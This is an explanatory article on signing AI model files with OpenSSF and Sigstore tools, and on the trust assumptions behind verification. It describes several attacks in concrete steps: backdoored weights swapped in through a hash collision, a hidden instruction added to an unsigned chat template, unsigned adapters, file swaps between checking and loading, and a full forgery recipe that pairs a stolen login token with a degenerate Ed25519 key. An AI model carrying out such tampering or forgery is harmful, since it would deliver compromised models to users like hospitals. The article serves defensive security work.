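# What a Signed AI Model Takes on Trust: Keys, Certificate Authorities and Signers

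## How a model is signed and what the signature is meant to prove

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files so that anyone who downloads the model can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. Software publishers have long signed programs in the same way. A released model consists mostly of a few very large files of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. It also includes some small files that a program needs to load and run the weights.

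A person who opens a weight file sees billions of numbers and cannot tell the right ones from slightly wrong ones. According to Google, a large general model is usually trained first, then a separate team adapts it to a particular task, and the adapted model goes into an application. Different teams, sometimes at different companies, usually handle these stages and pass the model on through model hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle that store models for others to download. At each handover an intruder could slightly alter the weights, insert code that runs when someone opens the file, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) add in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of a hub cannot tell whether an uploaded model matches what came out of training, or trace it back to its creator.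 A signature is meant to fill that gap in the model's provenance, the record of where it came from and how its developer produced it. The person or program that checks the signature before using the model is the verifier.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result.

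A hash alone can show that a model has been altered, provided the verifier got the correct hash from somewhere the attacker cannot reach. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) distinguishes hashes from signatures. An operator who writes the expected hash into a server's configuration, which Kliukovkin calls pinning, will catch any later change to the stored model. A signature still protects the operator when the attacker controls the storage and everything beside the model, unlike a hash printed on the download page, which an intruder who can swap the files there can usually swap too.

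Signatures depend on a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps one of them secret, the signing key, and hands out the other, the public key. From a message and the signing key a program computes a digital signature, a short string of bytes. Anyone with the public key can then test whether that message and that signing key produced it:

- Sign(signing key, message) gives a signature.
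- Verify(public key, message, signature) gives "accept" or "reject".

Signing programs first hash the content and then sign the short hash, as *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains. They therefore do not run the signing arithmetic over gigabytes of weights.

A public key is a number that doesn't show who owns it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Certificate authorities issue certificates, and a certificate is useful only to verifiers who trust the authority that issued it. One authority can certify another, which produces a chain of certificates. The chain ends at a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. The keys a verifier accepts this way are its root of trust.

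An identity provider is a service, such as Google or GitHub, that confirms who is logged in and issues a token, a small signed record of that confirmation. A transparency log is a public record of certificates and signatures. Anyone can inspect it, and its operator can add entries but not change or remove them. Some developers run a monitor, a program that watches the log for unexpected entries or altered history. A trusted timestamp is a third party's signed statement that a signature existed at a given time.

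### The OpenSSF specification

These parts are all older than model signing, but there was no agreed way to apply them to something as large as a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software, set out to supply one. Engineers from Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer built a signing library in its AI/ML working group over about a year and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. In June 2025 the group turned the library's signature format into a standard that other software can implement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the standard as neutral about keys, so a company can keep using whatever keys and authorities it already has.

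The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, then recommended the format in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). CoSAI's board approved the document in September, and OASIS Open announced it in November in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). By then, NVIDIA was already signing the models in its own catalogue.

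The design has been steady since. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on signing compressed models, lists bare keys, certificate chains and signing through a login, the same options the specification offered at its launch. The software is less settled than "version 1.0" might suggest. The listing for Sigstore's library *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classed the package as alpha.

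### Alder signs a model

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, releases a language model under this specification. Three of the release's five files hold the weights, one is a configuration file describing the model's architecture, and one is the tokenizer, the table a program uses to split text into the units the model works on.

Alder's signing program computes a hash of each of the model's files and lists the files with their hashes in a manifest. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

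| File | What it holds | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | first part of the weights | 4be1… |
| weights-2.safetensors | second part of the weights | c07a… |
| weights-3.safetensors | third part of the weights | 19d3… |
| config.json | architecture and settings | e852… |
| tokenizer.json | table for cutting up text | 7f60… |

For very large files, the program can hash fixed-size pieces, called shards, in parallel and list each hash in the manifest. It then puts the manifest into a canonical form, with one agreed order and layout, so that the same five files always give the same bytes. Alder's key signs those bytes, not the weights directly.

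Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix files from different releases, each with a valid signature, into a combination that the developer never put together. An attacker could do the same on purpose, for example by pairing this year's weights with last year's configuration. If Alder signed everything as one blob, a one-line change to a configuration file would force it to sign and redistribute the whole thing. With a manifest, Alder signs one small document that specifies the exact contents of all five files and ties them to the same release. The manifest covers only what Alder puts into it, a limit discussed under Assumption 1.

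Signing produces a single small file, `model.sig`, which sits beside the model and has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement (in-toto is a general format for signed statements about software). An envelope around the manifest holds the signature. The outermost layer, the bundle, adds whatever else a verifier needs, such as certificates. Because the signature is in a separate file, Alder does not need to change any model format. The signature format can hold more than hashes, including attestations, which are signed statements about a file, such as which build process produced it. The library's maintainers also intend to let developers put a model card, the document that describes a model, under the same signature.

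How Alder gets the key and the certificate is a separate choice, and the specification allows for two main routes.

On the certificate route, Alder generates one key pair and uses it for months or years. It asks a certificate authority, either a commercial one or one that a group of companies runs privately, to certify that the public key belongs to Alder. Alder signs each release's manifest with the same signing key, and the program copies the certificate chain into `model.sig`. Alder can keep the key in a hardware device, which the library has supported since version 1.1.0. The specification also permits a key pair without a certificate, or a certificate that Alder has issued to itself. Neither involves a certificate authority, so users have to get Alder's public key from Alder through a channel they already trust.

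On the login route, Alder has no long-lived key to guard. It uses Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free public signing services. An engineer starts the signing program, which generates a new key pair and opens a login page. She logs in as releases@alder.example through an identity provider (the library accepts Google, GitHub and Microsoft), and the provider issues a token for that account. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate for the public key. Sigstore's *Security model* specifies that this certificate contains the identity and the provider that confirmed it. The program signs the manifest and discards the signing key. It then records the event in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and stores proof of the log entry in `model.sig` with the certificate.

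The certificate lasts minutes, roughly long enough to sign one model. An automated build system can go through the same steps without a human, and the certificate then identifies the signer by the address of the build workflow instead of an email address.

Sigstore's launch post, *Taming the Wild West of ML*, recommends the login route as the default for every training pipeline. Google's practical reason is that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. The routes also leave different evidence. According to Red Hat, a signature file from the login route contains a log entry and a time, while one from the certificate route contains only the public key or the certificate chain. If Alder signs with its own long-lived key, it leaves no public record of the signing unless it arranges one separately.

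### A hospital checks the signature

After a hospital downloads the five files and `model.sig`, someone there has to decide what its software should accept before it can check anything. The library can sign with default settings but can't verify with them, because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, there are "no sensible defaults". On the login route, the hospital has to supply the identity it expects, releases@alder.example, and the identity provider that should have confirmed it. On the certificate route, it supplies the root certificate that Alder's chain should lead back to. The example command that Maruseac and colleagues published for the certificate route has no place for a name, so a hospital that trusts an authority with many customers would itself have to check the name in the certificate. A rule about which signers a verifier accepts for which models is called a verification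 policy.

The program now works through `model.sig`. It checks the certificate first, which on the certificate route means following the chain up to the root the hospital supplied. The login route needs more steps, which Sigstore sets out in its description of the client:

- The certificate must come from Sigstore's authority, and a trusted source of time must place the signature within the minutes when the certificate was valid. If there are several such sources, the signature has to pass against every one.
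- The certificate must contain evidence that the authority submitted it to a public log of certificates.
- The identity and the provider in the certificate must match the ones the hospital expects.
- The proof that the signature is in Rekor must be correct.

A certificate that expired two years ago is not a problem, because the time check only requires that it was valid when Alder signed.

Next the program verifies the signature over the manifest with the public key from the certificate. It then ignores the manifest for a moment, hashes the hospital's own copies of the files and compares the results with the signed list. In symbols, with H for the hash function and f₁ to f₅ for the files on the hospital's disk, the model passes if

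Verify(Alder's public key, manifest, signature) = accept, and H(fᵢ) = the hash listed for file i, for every i from 1 to 5.

A single mismatch makes verification fail. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing and verifying a small IBM model, then deleting `config.json` and verifying again. The program reported a signature mismatch although all the weights were intact.

The cryptography protects a user only if the checking program reports its result correctly. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the library fixed a fault in the command-line tool, which could report that verification had passed, and return a success code to the calling script, even though verification had failed. A hospital whose automated pipeline relied on that code could have loaded an altered model without any warning.

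Under CoSAI's advice, Alder should sign as soon as training ends, or at the latest when it stores the model in a hub, and the hospital should verify the signature right after the download and ideally again just before it loads the files into memory. The signature does not protect against changes made to the files before signing or after the last check. The hospital could instead rely on a mark on the model's page showing that the hub has verified the signature, but then it is trusting the hub's check.

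### From a valid signature to Alder's model

So far, the hospital has established only that someone able to use a particular signing key signed a particular list, and that the files on its disk match that list. It also wanted to know whether this is the model Alder meant to release and whether the model is what Alder says it is, but the signature check doesn't establish either.

A model can be altered before it is signed, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the files are the ones the producer meant to release. CoSAI says verification guarantees that nobody tampered with the files between signing and checking, and concludes that the consumer can be assured of having the model "that the Producer intended to release". But a page later it notes that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model after training and before publication. A signature that Alder made at publication would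 then cover the altered files and still verify. Google is more careful and makes its guarantee conditional on the training infrastructure being "trustworthy and not compromised".

CoSAI sorts signed claims about a model into claims of integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process and these inputs produced it) and other properties (it reached this score on this test). In its wording, each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", so the signature ties the claim to the claimant, and a consumer who catches a false claim can stop trusting that party. According to the introduction to model-signing 1.1.1, users can also check for themselves that claims about a model's integrity and provenance are true, without just having to trust whoever trained it. That is right for integrity, since the hospital recomputes the hashes, but not for provenance in general. If Alder signs a statement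 that it trained the model only on licensed text, the hospital can confirm that Alder made the statement, but the signature gives it no way to inspect the training data. CoSAI likewise says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

The step from "the signature verifies" to "this is the model Alder meant to release, as described" rests on seven assumptions:

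1. The signed files are the model that runs.
2. Nobody can forge a signature, or swap in a different file with the same hash.
3. Only Alder can make Alder's key sign.
4. Certificate authorities and identity providers vouch for the right party.
5. If someone misuses a key, a login or a certificate, somebody notices, can date the misuse and withdraws trust.
6. The verifier knows which signer to expect.
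7. Alder is honest and knows what it is signing.

The assumptions behind a signature can fail in different ways. If signatures were forgeable, the hospital could not even tell that the holder of a particular key had signed this exact file. If a thief has Alder's key, or an authority has issued a certificate in Alder's name to a stranger, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong person. The same can happen without any theft if the hospital expects the wrong signer. Alder's own staff can also use Alder's key to sign a model that does not match its description, and every check the hospital runs will succeed.

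Revocation, the public withdrawal of trust in a key, certificate or signed file, is part of the fifth assumption because the other defences sometimes fail. A verifier relies on someone having detected any earlier key theft.

### Three grades of checkability

The assumptions also differ in who can discover that one is false, when, and from what evidence. Three grades are enough to sort them, based on what happens if an assumption fails.

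An assumption is *checked on the spot* if its failure makes the verifier's own check fail before the model runs. The verifier needs only the model's files, the signature file, and the keys and expectations it already holds. The deleted configuration file in Red Hat's demonstration is an example, because the user could detect it without anyone's help.

A failure is *detectable later* if verification still succeeds but the failure leaves a trace that someone can find afterwards. The developer, a monitor, an outside researcher or another customer may find it hours or years after the hospital started using the model. The term means only that the evidence exists where a person could look, not that anyone will look or tell the hospital.

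A claim about a signed model is *taken on trust* if verification would succeed even if the claim were false, and outsiders could not ordinarily expect to find a trace of the falsehood. The verifier can still have reasons for its trust, such as the developer's reputation, a contract or an auditor's report, but these are reasons to believe the people involved, not tests of the particular model.

Parts of the same assumption can fall into different grades, since some may be checkable on the spot and others not. The grade can also depend on the signing route, since Alder's login route leaves a public log entry and its certificate route does not. It can differ by party too, since Alder's engineers can see things about their own signing key that the hospital never will.

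## Assumption 1: the signed files are the model that runs

When the hospital's check succeeds, the five files on its disk match the list that Alder signed. Google (2025) made a broader claim when it announced the signing library, saying that users can verify that the model an application uses is exactly the one its developers created. The check supports that claim only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash as one of Alder's, the manifest lists everything that affects how the model behaves, and the program that runs the model loads the same bytes that the checking program hashed.

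The hashes are in good shape. The other two conditions can fail in ordinary use, sometimes without any attacker.

### Two files with the same hash

The manifest protects a file only as long as nobody can find another file with the same hash. Such files exist, because SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and there are infinitely many possible files, so the protection depends on how hard they are to find. *Sentry* gives the usual informal requirement, which cryptographers call collision resistance, that it should be difficult to find two inputs with the same output.

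The exact definition starts with a family of hash functions H_k, where k is a public value, chosen at random, that picks one function from the family. The family is collision-resistant if every efficient algorithm that receives k has only a negligible chance of producing two inputs x and x′ with

x ≠ x′ and H_k(x) = H_k(x′).

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of k, and "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any such polynomial. The definition needs a random k because, for a single fixed function, some short program contains a colliding pair, even if nobody knows which program that is. SHA-256 is a single fixed function, so the practical claim is that nobody knows a method of finding collisions with much less computation than blind search.

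Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by blind search is infeasible. Someone who hashes q files has about q²/2 pairs to compare, and with an n-bit hash each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A match becomes likely after roughly 2^(n/2) hashes, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible values. For SHA-256, a match would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or about ten billion years on a machine computing 10²¹ hashes a second.

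In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of messages with the same hash under MD5, an older function with 128-bit hashes. They found the pairs with far less work than blind search would take, and an ordinary laptop can now produce such a pair in seconds. Later attacks let the attacker choose two quite different files and add a short stretch of computed bytes to each so that their hashes match.

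Suppose Alder used MD5 and a contractor prepared the final weights. The contractor could make a harmless file and a backdoored file with the same hash, putting the extra bytes needed to make the hashes match in a part of each file that the model never uses. Alder would test the harmless file and sign it. The contractor could then swap in the backdoored file, and the hospital's check would still succeed.

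Someone who had no part in making Alder's file has a harder task, because he must match a hash that is already fixed. Nobody has published a practical way to do that, even for MD5. Insiders and suppliers could therefore exploit a broken hash function well before outsiders could. Red Hat lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the functions the signing library supports, and neither has a known collision. Assumption 2 covers whether someone could forge the signature over the manifest.

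### What the manifest covers

The manifest can cover datasets as well as the model's own files, according to Maruseac and colleagues. Each entry includes the file's path, so the check also fails if someone swaps the names of two weight files. But Alder decides which files go into the folder, and a model's behaviour also depends on things outside that folder.

One of these is the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model reads, with markers for who said what. Suppose Alder's next release includes its template as a sixth file, and someone makes one of the following changes after Alder signs the release.

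| Change | In the manifest? | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| One number in `weights-2.safetensors` | Yes | Yes |
| Two entries exchanged in `tokenizer.json` | Yes | Yes |
| An added line in the chat template that Alder shipped | Yes | Yes |
| An added line in a chat template built into the hospital's application | No | No |
| A changed Python file that Alder shipped in the folder to load the model | Yes | Yes |
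| A changed loading library on the hospital's server | No | No |
| A changed `README.md` that Alder told the signing program to ignore | No | No |

The chat template is an attractive target because an attacker can tamper with it without changing the weights. One extra line could insert a hidden instruction into every conversation that mentions a particular drug. Alder's signature protects the template only if the application uses the one in the signed folder, and applications can supply their own.

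The original release had no template file, so an attacker could add one. A program that checked only the files listed in the manifest would find five correct hashes and accept the folder. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure, before verifying, that nobody has added, removed or modified any file, which implies that an extra file also makes the check fail. The hospital should confirm that its own settings are as strict.

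The code that loads the model needs similar care. If Alder's `config.json` tells the loader to fetch a Python file from another site, the signature covers the address but not the file. The signature also doesn't cover the libraries installed on the hospital's server, which can change without any attack. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) points out that a saved model can stay identical byte for byte while the software around it changes, and that no hash of the model will show this. A new library version may not affect the model's output, so it is a reason to test the model again, not proof that something is wrong.

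Signers can deliberately leave some files out of the signature. Sigstore documents a setting that excludes chosen paths from the hash, with `README.md` as its example. Many hubs distribute models through Git, a version control system, and the tool skips Git's own files by default, according to *rh model signing*, the PyPI listing for Red Hat's build. Leaving out these files is mostly harmless because the loader doesn't read them, but a changed README can still mislead people about what the model is for. Users can also name paths to ignore when verifying, as IBM's published command shows. A hospital that copies such a command from a web page accepts its exclusions, and one more exclusion could leave the chat template unchecked.

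### Changes between the check and the load

Suppose the manifest covers everything and every hash matches. The checking program opens `weights-1.safetensors`, computes its hash and closes it. Later, the loading program opens a file with the same name. If someone has replaced the file in between, the model that runs is not the one the hospital checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

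The attacker needs only permission to write to the folder, and many accounts may have that permission on a shared network drive. Alder's signature remains valid for the files that the hospital checked, but it does not cover the replacements. Another check would catch the swap if the replacements were still there, but a careful attacker would put the originals back once the model had loaded. An innocent update can also replace the files after the check, for example if a scheduled job fetches a newer release into the folder.

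Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a second, later window for tampering. The check usually runs on the computer's main processor, the CPU, but large models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel and have their own memory. An attacker who can reach the GPU's memory, or the connection to it, could alter the weights after they pass the check on the CPU. This takes much deeper access than writing to a folder, and someone with that access could probably do other damage to the hospital's system. For most users, tampering in the folder is the more pressing problem.

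A loader can make sure the bytes it checks are the ones it loads by reading each file into memory once, hashing those bytes and building the model from them. The hospital could also copy the files to read-only storage and check them there.

### Quantised and converted copies

Many users run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the developer released. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Storing Alder's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the weight files to about a quarter of their size. Every quantised weight file has a new hash, so the check against `model.sig` correctly fails. The original signature then gives no direct evidence about the copy. It still identifies the files the copy should have come from, which is useful if the hospital can establish that the copy was made from them.

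The hospital can verify Alder's original files, run the conversion itself with software it trusts, and sign the result with its own key. If the conversion always gives the same output for the same input, someone else who holds the signed original can repeat it and compare hashes. Alternatively, Alder can quantise the model and sign that copy as a separate release. A stranger's signature on a quantised copy shows who published it but not that the conversion was faithful.

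C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for signed records of where digital files came from, covers a simpler case in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The signed record of an uncompressed dataset can name the compressed original as an ingredient. If the compression is lossless, a user can unpack the original again and check whether the result matches. Quantisation discards information, so nobody can recover Alder's weights from the quantised copy and check those instead.

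Converting a model to another file format changes the bytes of the file, so the signature check fails even if all the model's numbers stay the same. A hospital that often sees this may get used to ignoring failed checks, which would be worse than having no signature.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif treats fine-tuning, quantisation and serving as separate stages at which someone could tamper with a model or substitute another. He notes that Sigstore signs model files "at rest". Spoczynski and Melara conclude that each transformation needs a new measurement and a new signature. A production system may keep thousands of fine-tuned variants and several quantised versions, so it could need many signatures.

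### Adapters on a signed base model

An adapter is a small file of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original files. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the large tables of numbers, or matrices, inside the model. For a weight matrix W it supplies two thin matrices A and B, and the program computes with

W′ = W + BA

instead of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many, yet their product can change every entry of W.

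The hospital can therefore download Alder's signed base model, verify it, add someone else's adapter and run a model that behaves quite differently. The signature still shows that the base is Alder's, but it gives no evidence about the combination, and the adapter could contain a backdoor. This case is easy to misread because the check succeeds and all the original files are present. If someone instead merges the adapter into the weights and saves the result, the check fails, which at least warns the user.

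Verifying an adapter requires its maker's signature and the hash of the base model it was made for. Without that hash, someone could pair a properly signed adapter with the wrong base model. Spoczynski and Melara call for checks that cover both the adapter and the base model and keep them cryptographically bound. They add that some systems combine several models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime, and that current methods cannot verify such a combination while still checking its parts efficiently.

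### The cost of hashing a large model

The obvious remedy for most of these gaps is to check again, as late as possible, every time the model loads. OpenSSF recommends checking each time anyone uses the model. With a large model this is slow. Suppose Alder's weights take up 140 GB, which is 70 billion weights at two bytes each, and the hospital's CPU hashes 2 GB a second:

140 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 70 seconds.

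That delay is tolerable once a week, but it is a nuisance for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises, because each server would spend more than a minute hashing before it could answer anything. It also lengthens the time between checking a file and loading it. If the program hashes three equal weight files one after the other, it finishes the first after about 23 seconds, which leaves an attacker at least 47 seconds to replace it.

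A rate of 2 GB a second is a fair middle value. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or between 1.4 and 2.8 GB a second. Hashing can be slower. In *Sentry*, the 1.6-billion-parameter language model GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function, or about a third of a gigabyte a second. Hashing shards in parallel helps until disk speed becomes the limit.

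*Sentry* moves the hashing onto the GPU, after the weights have arrived there. The program cuts each layer of the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of threads hash the blocks at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. The program compares the final hash with the one the model's developer signed. An attacker gains nothing by swapping files on the disk, because the check covers the weights that the GPU is about to use.

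The measured speedup depends heavily on the hash function. Hashing the layers in place was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, with the largest speedup for GPT2-XL under SHA-3. With SHA-256, which the OpenSSF tools commonly use, the speedup was smaller, at 1.1 to 30 times across all the layouts tested, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for SHA-256. Hashing in place needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Copying all the layers into one continuous block first would have doubled the memory needed.

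The measurements don't cover a model as large as Alder's. GPT2-XL takes up 8.6 GB, a sixteenth of Alder's 140 GB, and Alder's model would not fit on the 48 GB GPU used for most of the tests. *Sentry* runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. It also hashes the weights in memory, not the files on disk, so the hospital could not compare its result with the file hashes in Alder's existing `model.sig`. Alder would have to sign the tree's hash as well. But the check should still pass if the file format changes, as long as the numbers and their order stay the same. The tokenizer, the chat template and the loading code are not weights, so they still need the ordinary file check.

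Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar design. Their program also hashes on the GPU and builds a Merkle tree, and it can reuse earlier results for parts of a model that have not changed. For further protection, they want the whole process to run in an isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot tamper with, using Intel hardware features that would extend the isolation to the GPU. They say this kind of tamper-proof verification depends on future hardware.

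They claim that checking a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, but they give less evidence than *Sentry* does, because their discussion of scaling describes trends without timings. Moving 100 GB to a GPU would alone take about three seconds at the 32 GB a second they quote for the connection. They also claim a latency below one millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than a terabyte a second.

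The paper's sample code reopens the gap between checking a model and loading it. The loader reads and hashes the model file, then opens the file again by name to load the model, so someone could replace the file between the two steps. The code also marks the file as intact once it has computed a hash, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies the signers' keys. The method for models too large for the GPU's memory has a related weakness. It hashes one piece at a time and frees the memory after each, so the model has to be loaded again before it can run. These weaknesses are not inherent to hashing on the GPU, but a hospital that adopted the published loader would not get the protection the paper describes.

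### Checks before a file is opened

For some file formats, even checking the file immediately after loading it is too late. Python programs often save models with a tool called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. Alder's safetensors files hold only data, but many older and smaller models still come as pickles.

Dhekne's library, Modelstamp, performs its checks before it opens the file. It saves a manifest beside the model, and when someone loads the model it works through these steps:

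1. Read the manifest and confirm that it is well formed.
2. If the user requires it, check an authentication code made with a secret key that the producer and the verifier share.
3. Confirm that the model file exists, and compare its size and then its SHA-256 hash with the manifest.
4. Compare the installed Python version and the relevant packages with those recorded when the producer saved the model.
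5. Open the file.

A wrong size, hash or authentication code stops the process. By default, changed packages produce only a warning. Dhekne tested 14 combinations of package changes, and Modelstamp flagged every relevant change and ignored every irrelevant one. Hashing ran at 307 to 312 MiB a second, so a 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds. At that rate, Alder's 140 GB would take about seven minutes.

Modelstamp's package check comes closest among these tools to checking the loading code, but it would do little for Alder's model. It tracks nine packages, including scikit-learn and NumPy, which suit traditional statistical models. It does not track GPU drivers or PyTorch, the library that runs many large language models. It also compares version numbers, not the packages' code, so a tampered package with the right version number would pass.

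Dhekne reports that Modelstamp rejected four of eight deliberate attacks and accepted the other four, as its design predicted. It accepted a replaced model with a matching new manifest when the user required no authentication code, an edited description in an unauthenticated manifest, a replacement made by someone who held the shared key, and an old but genuine model put in place of the current one. Requiring a public-key signature from the right signer stops the first two attacks, but a signature alone doesn't show that a newer release exists.

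### Who can check, and when

Only the hospital can establish what it loads. It can check the files in the manifest immediately, using only those files and `model.sig`, provided its software hashes the same bytes that it then runs. If checking and loading are separate steps, a file could be swapped between them, and the hospital could detect this later only if the altered file is still there or it recorded the hashes at loading time. Keeping that record takes little extra work when the loader already computes the hashes.

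A model hub can verify a signature when a developer uploads the model, as Sigstore proposes, which catches damage before thousands of people download the files. Neither the hub nor Alder can detect later changes on the hospital's disk, but Alder can make the hospital's job easier by putting the chat template and any custom loading code in the signed folder, and by signing its own quantised copies and adapters.

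Hospital staff can list the software packages installed around the model and compare them with a set they have tested, but Alder's signature provides no reference for that comparison. If they rely on the signature alone, they have to trust that software. Someone who uses Alder's model through another company's online service has no files to hash, so they have to take the company's word for which model is running unless the company can supply evidence from the hardware itself.

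## Assumption 2: signatures cannot be forged

A list of correct hashes is useful only if Alder signed it. An attacker who could forge signatures that verify under Alder's public key could write a manifest for a backdoored model, sign it as Alder and upload the release to a hub, without swapping any files on the hospital's disk. Every step of the hospital's check would succeed.

### The definition and its gaps

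Cryptographers define unforgeability as a game between an attacker and an honest signer:

1. The signer generates a random key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the signer messages of his choice, one after another, and receives a valid signature on each. He can study the earlier signatures before he picks the next message.
3. The attacker outputs a message m and a signature s. He wins if Verify(public key, m, s) = accept and he never asked for a signature on m.

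A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning, where "efficient" and "negligible" mean the same as they did for hash functions under Assumption 1. The full name of this property is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack.

The game is designed to favour the attacker. A contractor might get Alder to sign small files that he has prepared, and anyone can collect the signatures on Alder's published releases. A forgery counts even if the message is gibberish. A scheme that is secure in this game will also resist a forger who has seen only a few signatures and needs to forge one on a particular manifest.

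However, the definition assumes that the signer picks the key at random. In October 2026, Helme reported in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that he had recovered several private keys belonging to the certificate authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. The signature algorithm had no fault, but anyone could have found those keys by trying small numbers in turn, then signed with them.

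The attacker in the game also cannot choose the public key. Real systems often accept public keys from strangers, and some keys are malformed in ways that break the arithmetic. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26007* describes a cryptographic library that loaded public keys without checking that they belonged to the correct set of points on the curve, so an attacker could supply a key from a tiny subset instead.

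Finally, the definition concerns Verify as the mathematicians wrote it, and programmers can get it wrong. The command-line fault that version 1.0.1 of the model-signing library repaired was of this kind. Sigstore's other software has had several more:

- Its JavaScript code let someone change the label that states what type of content an envelope holds, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48758* explains. The code kept only the last byte of each character, so "š" and "a" produced the same bytes and the signature still passed.
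- Its command-line tool Cosign could accept a log entry that had nothing to do with the signed file, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*. An attacker who already had the victim's key or login could use this to keep the victim from finding the signing in the log. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed it.
- Its Go library did not compare a signature's timestamp with the expiry date of a long-lived key that had no certificate, so someone with an expired key could still make signatures that passed. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) rates the severity as low and gives 1.2.1 as the repaired version.

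Only the JavaScript fault comes close to a forgery as the game defines it, since the attacker ends up with a valid signature on something the signer never signed. The other two faults help an attacker who already has a key or a login.

### One signature for every message

On 3 December 2026 the software-security company Chainguard disclosed a worse flaw, which combined a key chosen by the attacker with a missing check. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore accepted a degenerate value as a public key for the signature scheme Ed25519. Under that key, one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message.

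Ed25519 does its arithmetic on the points of a particular curve. Any two points add up to a third, and a whole number times a point means adding the point to itself that many times. Everyone starts from the same point B. Alder's program derives a secret number a and publishes the point A = aB. To sign a message M, it derives a second secret number r, used only for this message, and computes

R = rB,
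k = H(R, A, M),
S = r + ka,

where H is the hash function SHA-512 and the program keeps only the remainder of S after division by a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier recomputes k and accepts if

SB = R + kA.

A genuine signature passes because SB = (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB) = R + kA. The message M enters the equation only through k, so altering M changes k and the two sides are no longer equal. Computing a new S that makes them equal again would require the secret scalar a.

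The curve has an identity point, written O here, which behaves like zero. Adding it to another point changes nothing, and every multiple of it is O. If A = O, then kA = O for every k, and the equation reduces to SB = R, which no longer depends on the message. Anyone can then choose a number S, compute R = SB and have a signature that passes for all messages. The simplest choice is S = 0 and R = O.

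For a small example, suppose remainders after division by 13 replace the curve's points and B = 2. Two different messages give k = 4 and k = 9.

| | Ordinary key: a = 5, A = 10 | Degenerate key: A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | R = 6, S = 10 | R = 6, S = 3 |
| Left side, S × B | 20, remainder 7 | 6 |
| Right side for k = 4 | 46, remainder 7: accept | 6: accept |
| Right side for k = 9 | 96, remainder 5: reject | 6: accept |

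(With numbers this small anyone can work out a from A by division. On the real curve nobody knows a feasible way to do it.)

An honest program never produces the identity point as a public key, because the secret number would have to be zero. Ed25519 therefore still meets the definition of unforgeability. Bernstein, Duif and colleagues estimate in *Ed25519* that the best known attacks take more than 2¹⁴⁰ bit operations, and Chainguard's finding does not change that figure. However, a stranger could submit such a key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Requiring the stranger to prove control of the key by signing something would not have prevented this, because the fixed signature passes that test too.

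### How a ten-minute certificate became permanent

A degenerate key is harmless until somebody attaches a trusted name to it. An attack on Alder would go like this:

1. The attacker steals one login token for releases@alder.example (Assumption 3 covers how). He sends it to Fulcio with the identity point as his public key and receives a certificate in Alder's name, valid for about ten minutes.
2. Within those ten minutes he obtains a trusted timestamp for the fixed signature.
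3. A year later he builds a backdoored model, writes a manifest for it, and attaches the old certificate, the fixed signature and the old timestamp.

The hospital's program finds a certificate from the right authority, with the right identity, and a timestamp from within the ten minutes. The signature verifies against the new manifest because it verifies against any manifest.

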